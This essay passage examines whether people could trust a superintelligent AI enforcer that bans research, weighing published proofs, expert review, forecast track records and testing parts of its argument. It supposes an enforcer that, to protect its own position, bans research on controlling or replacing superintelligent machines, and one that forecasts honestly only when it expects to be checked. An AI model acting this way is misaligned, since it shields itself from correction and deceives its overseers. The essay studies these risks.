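Suppose the enforcer's predictions are excellent. It announces that a promising method for making batteries will lead, eight discoveries later, to a weapon that anyone could build at home, and it forbids the research. When people ask for its reasons, it replies that a full explanation would teach them how to make the weapon.

A superintelligent enforcer may know enough to justify banning a line of research, but the public would still face the knowledge problem. Twenty uneventful years would give people no reason to think the ban was necessary, because such a period is equally likely whether the ban worked or the research was harmless.

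Some classifications would be easier to accept, because people can often check an explanation that they could not have found themselves. It took decades to discover how CFCs destroy ozone, but the mechanism fits into two short equations, and other chemists could test it in a laboratory. A superintelligence could publish reasons like these, and it could write any mathematical part of its argument as a formal proof for ordinary software to check. The proof would show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people would still have to judge whether the assumptions are true.

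If the reasons are too dangerous to publish, the enforcer could show them to a few trusted scientists, but they might find the argument very hard to judge. In the TASTE study, experienced researchers evaluating proposals in their own field agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussion. An argument that runs through eight undiscovered technologies would be much harder to assess, and the only expert able to explain it would be the enforcer whose work they were checking. They could ask a second AI system, but one trained on similar data might make the same mistake.

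A mistaken enforcer, or one that wanted to protect its own position, could make the same announcement about the batteries. It could also classify research into controlling or replacing superintelligent machines as too dangerous to continue. People would be least able to detect an abuse of power in that field, because the ban on rival AI systems would also stop them from building a machine that could check the enforcer's claims.

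### Trust based on a record of predictions

People often trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Most passengers could not check an airliner's design, but they know that airliners seldom crash. A superintelligence could earn trust in the same way by making many predictions that people can check.

Kanke's study suggests how to arrange this. The enforcer would submit sealed forecasts of the results of thousands of ordinary experiments, such as whether a solvent will persist in soil or a drug will damage the liver. Independent laboratories would then run every experiment, including those the enforcer considered pointless. This would reveal the dangers it missed and the false alarms that a ban would have hidden.

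If the enforcer had correctly predicted thousands of surprising results, people would have much more reason to take its warning about batteries seriously. They might reasonably accept a short hold without other evidence, since a mistaken one would do them little harm.

A forecaster's track record would be less useful for judging very small risks. If it has made n independent predictions of the same kind without an error, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 error-free predictions, and a rate below 1 in a million would take about three million. Yet a decision to ban a technology can depend on risks that small if the possible loss is great enough.

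Errors of this size would hardly affect a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance, another gives it a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores differ by only about a millionth, although the first forecast may justify a ban when the second does not.

Catastrophes that have never occurred also provide no examples to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of research ideas, with known results, for training models to predict which idea will do better. Nobody can assemble a similar dataset of catastrophes that destroyed civilization. The enforcer would have to apply what it had learned from solvents and drugs to very different events, and nobody could tell from its record whether it did so correctly.

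A record of accurate forecasts is also better evidence of ability than of honesty, because an enforcer could forecast accurately when it expected people to check and mislead them otherwise. People could test it with questions whose answers they secretly knew, but they would have to hide this from a machine much better than they are at working out what others know.

They could learn more by testing parts of the argument for a particular ban. In the battery example, the enforcer could predict the first two of the eight discoveries that lead to the weapon, and a guarded laboratory could try to make them. If both predictions came true, the rest of the warning would become more credible. But the laboratory would also have completed two of the steps to the weapon, and the other six predictions would still be untested.
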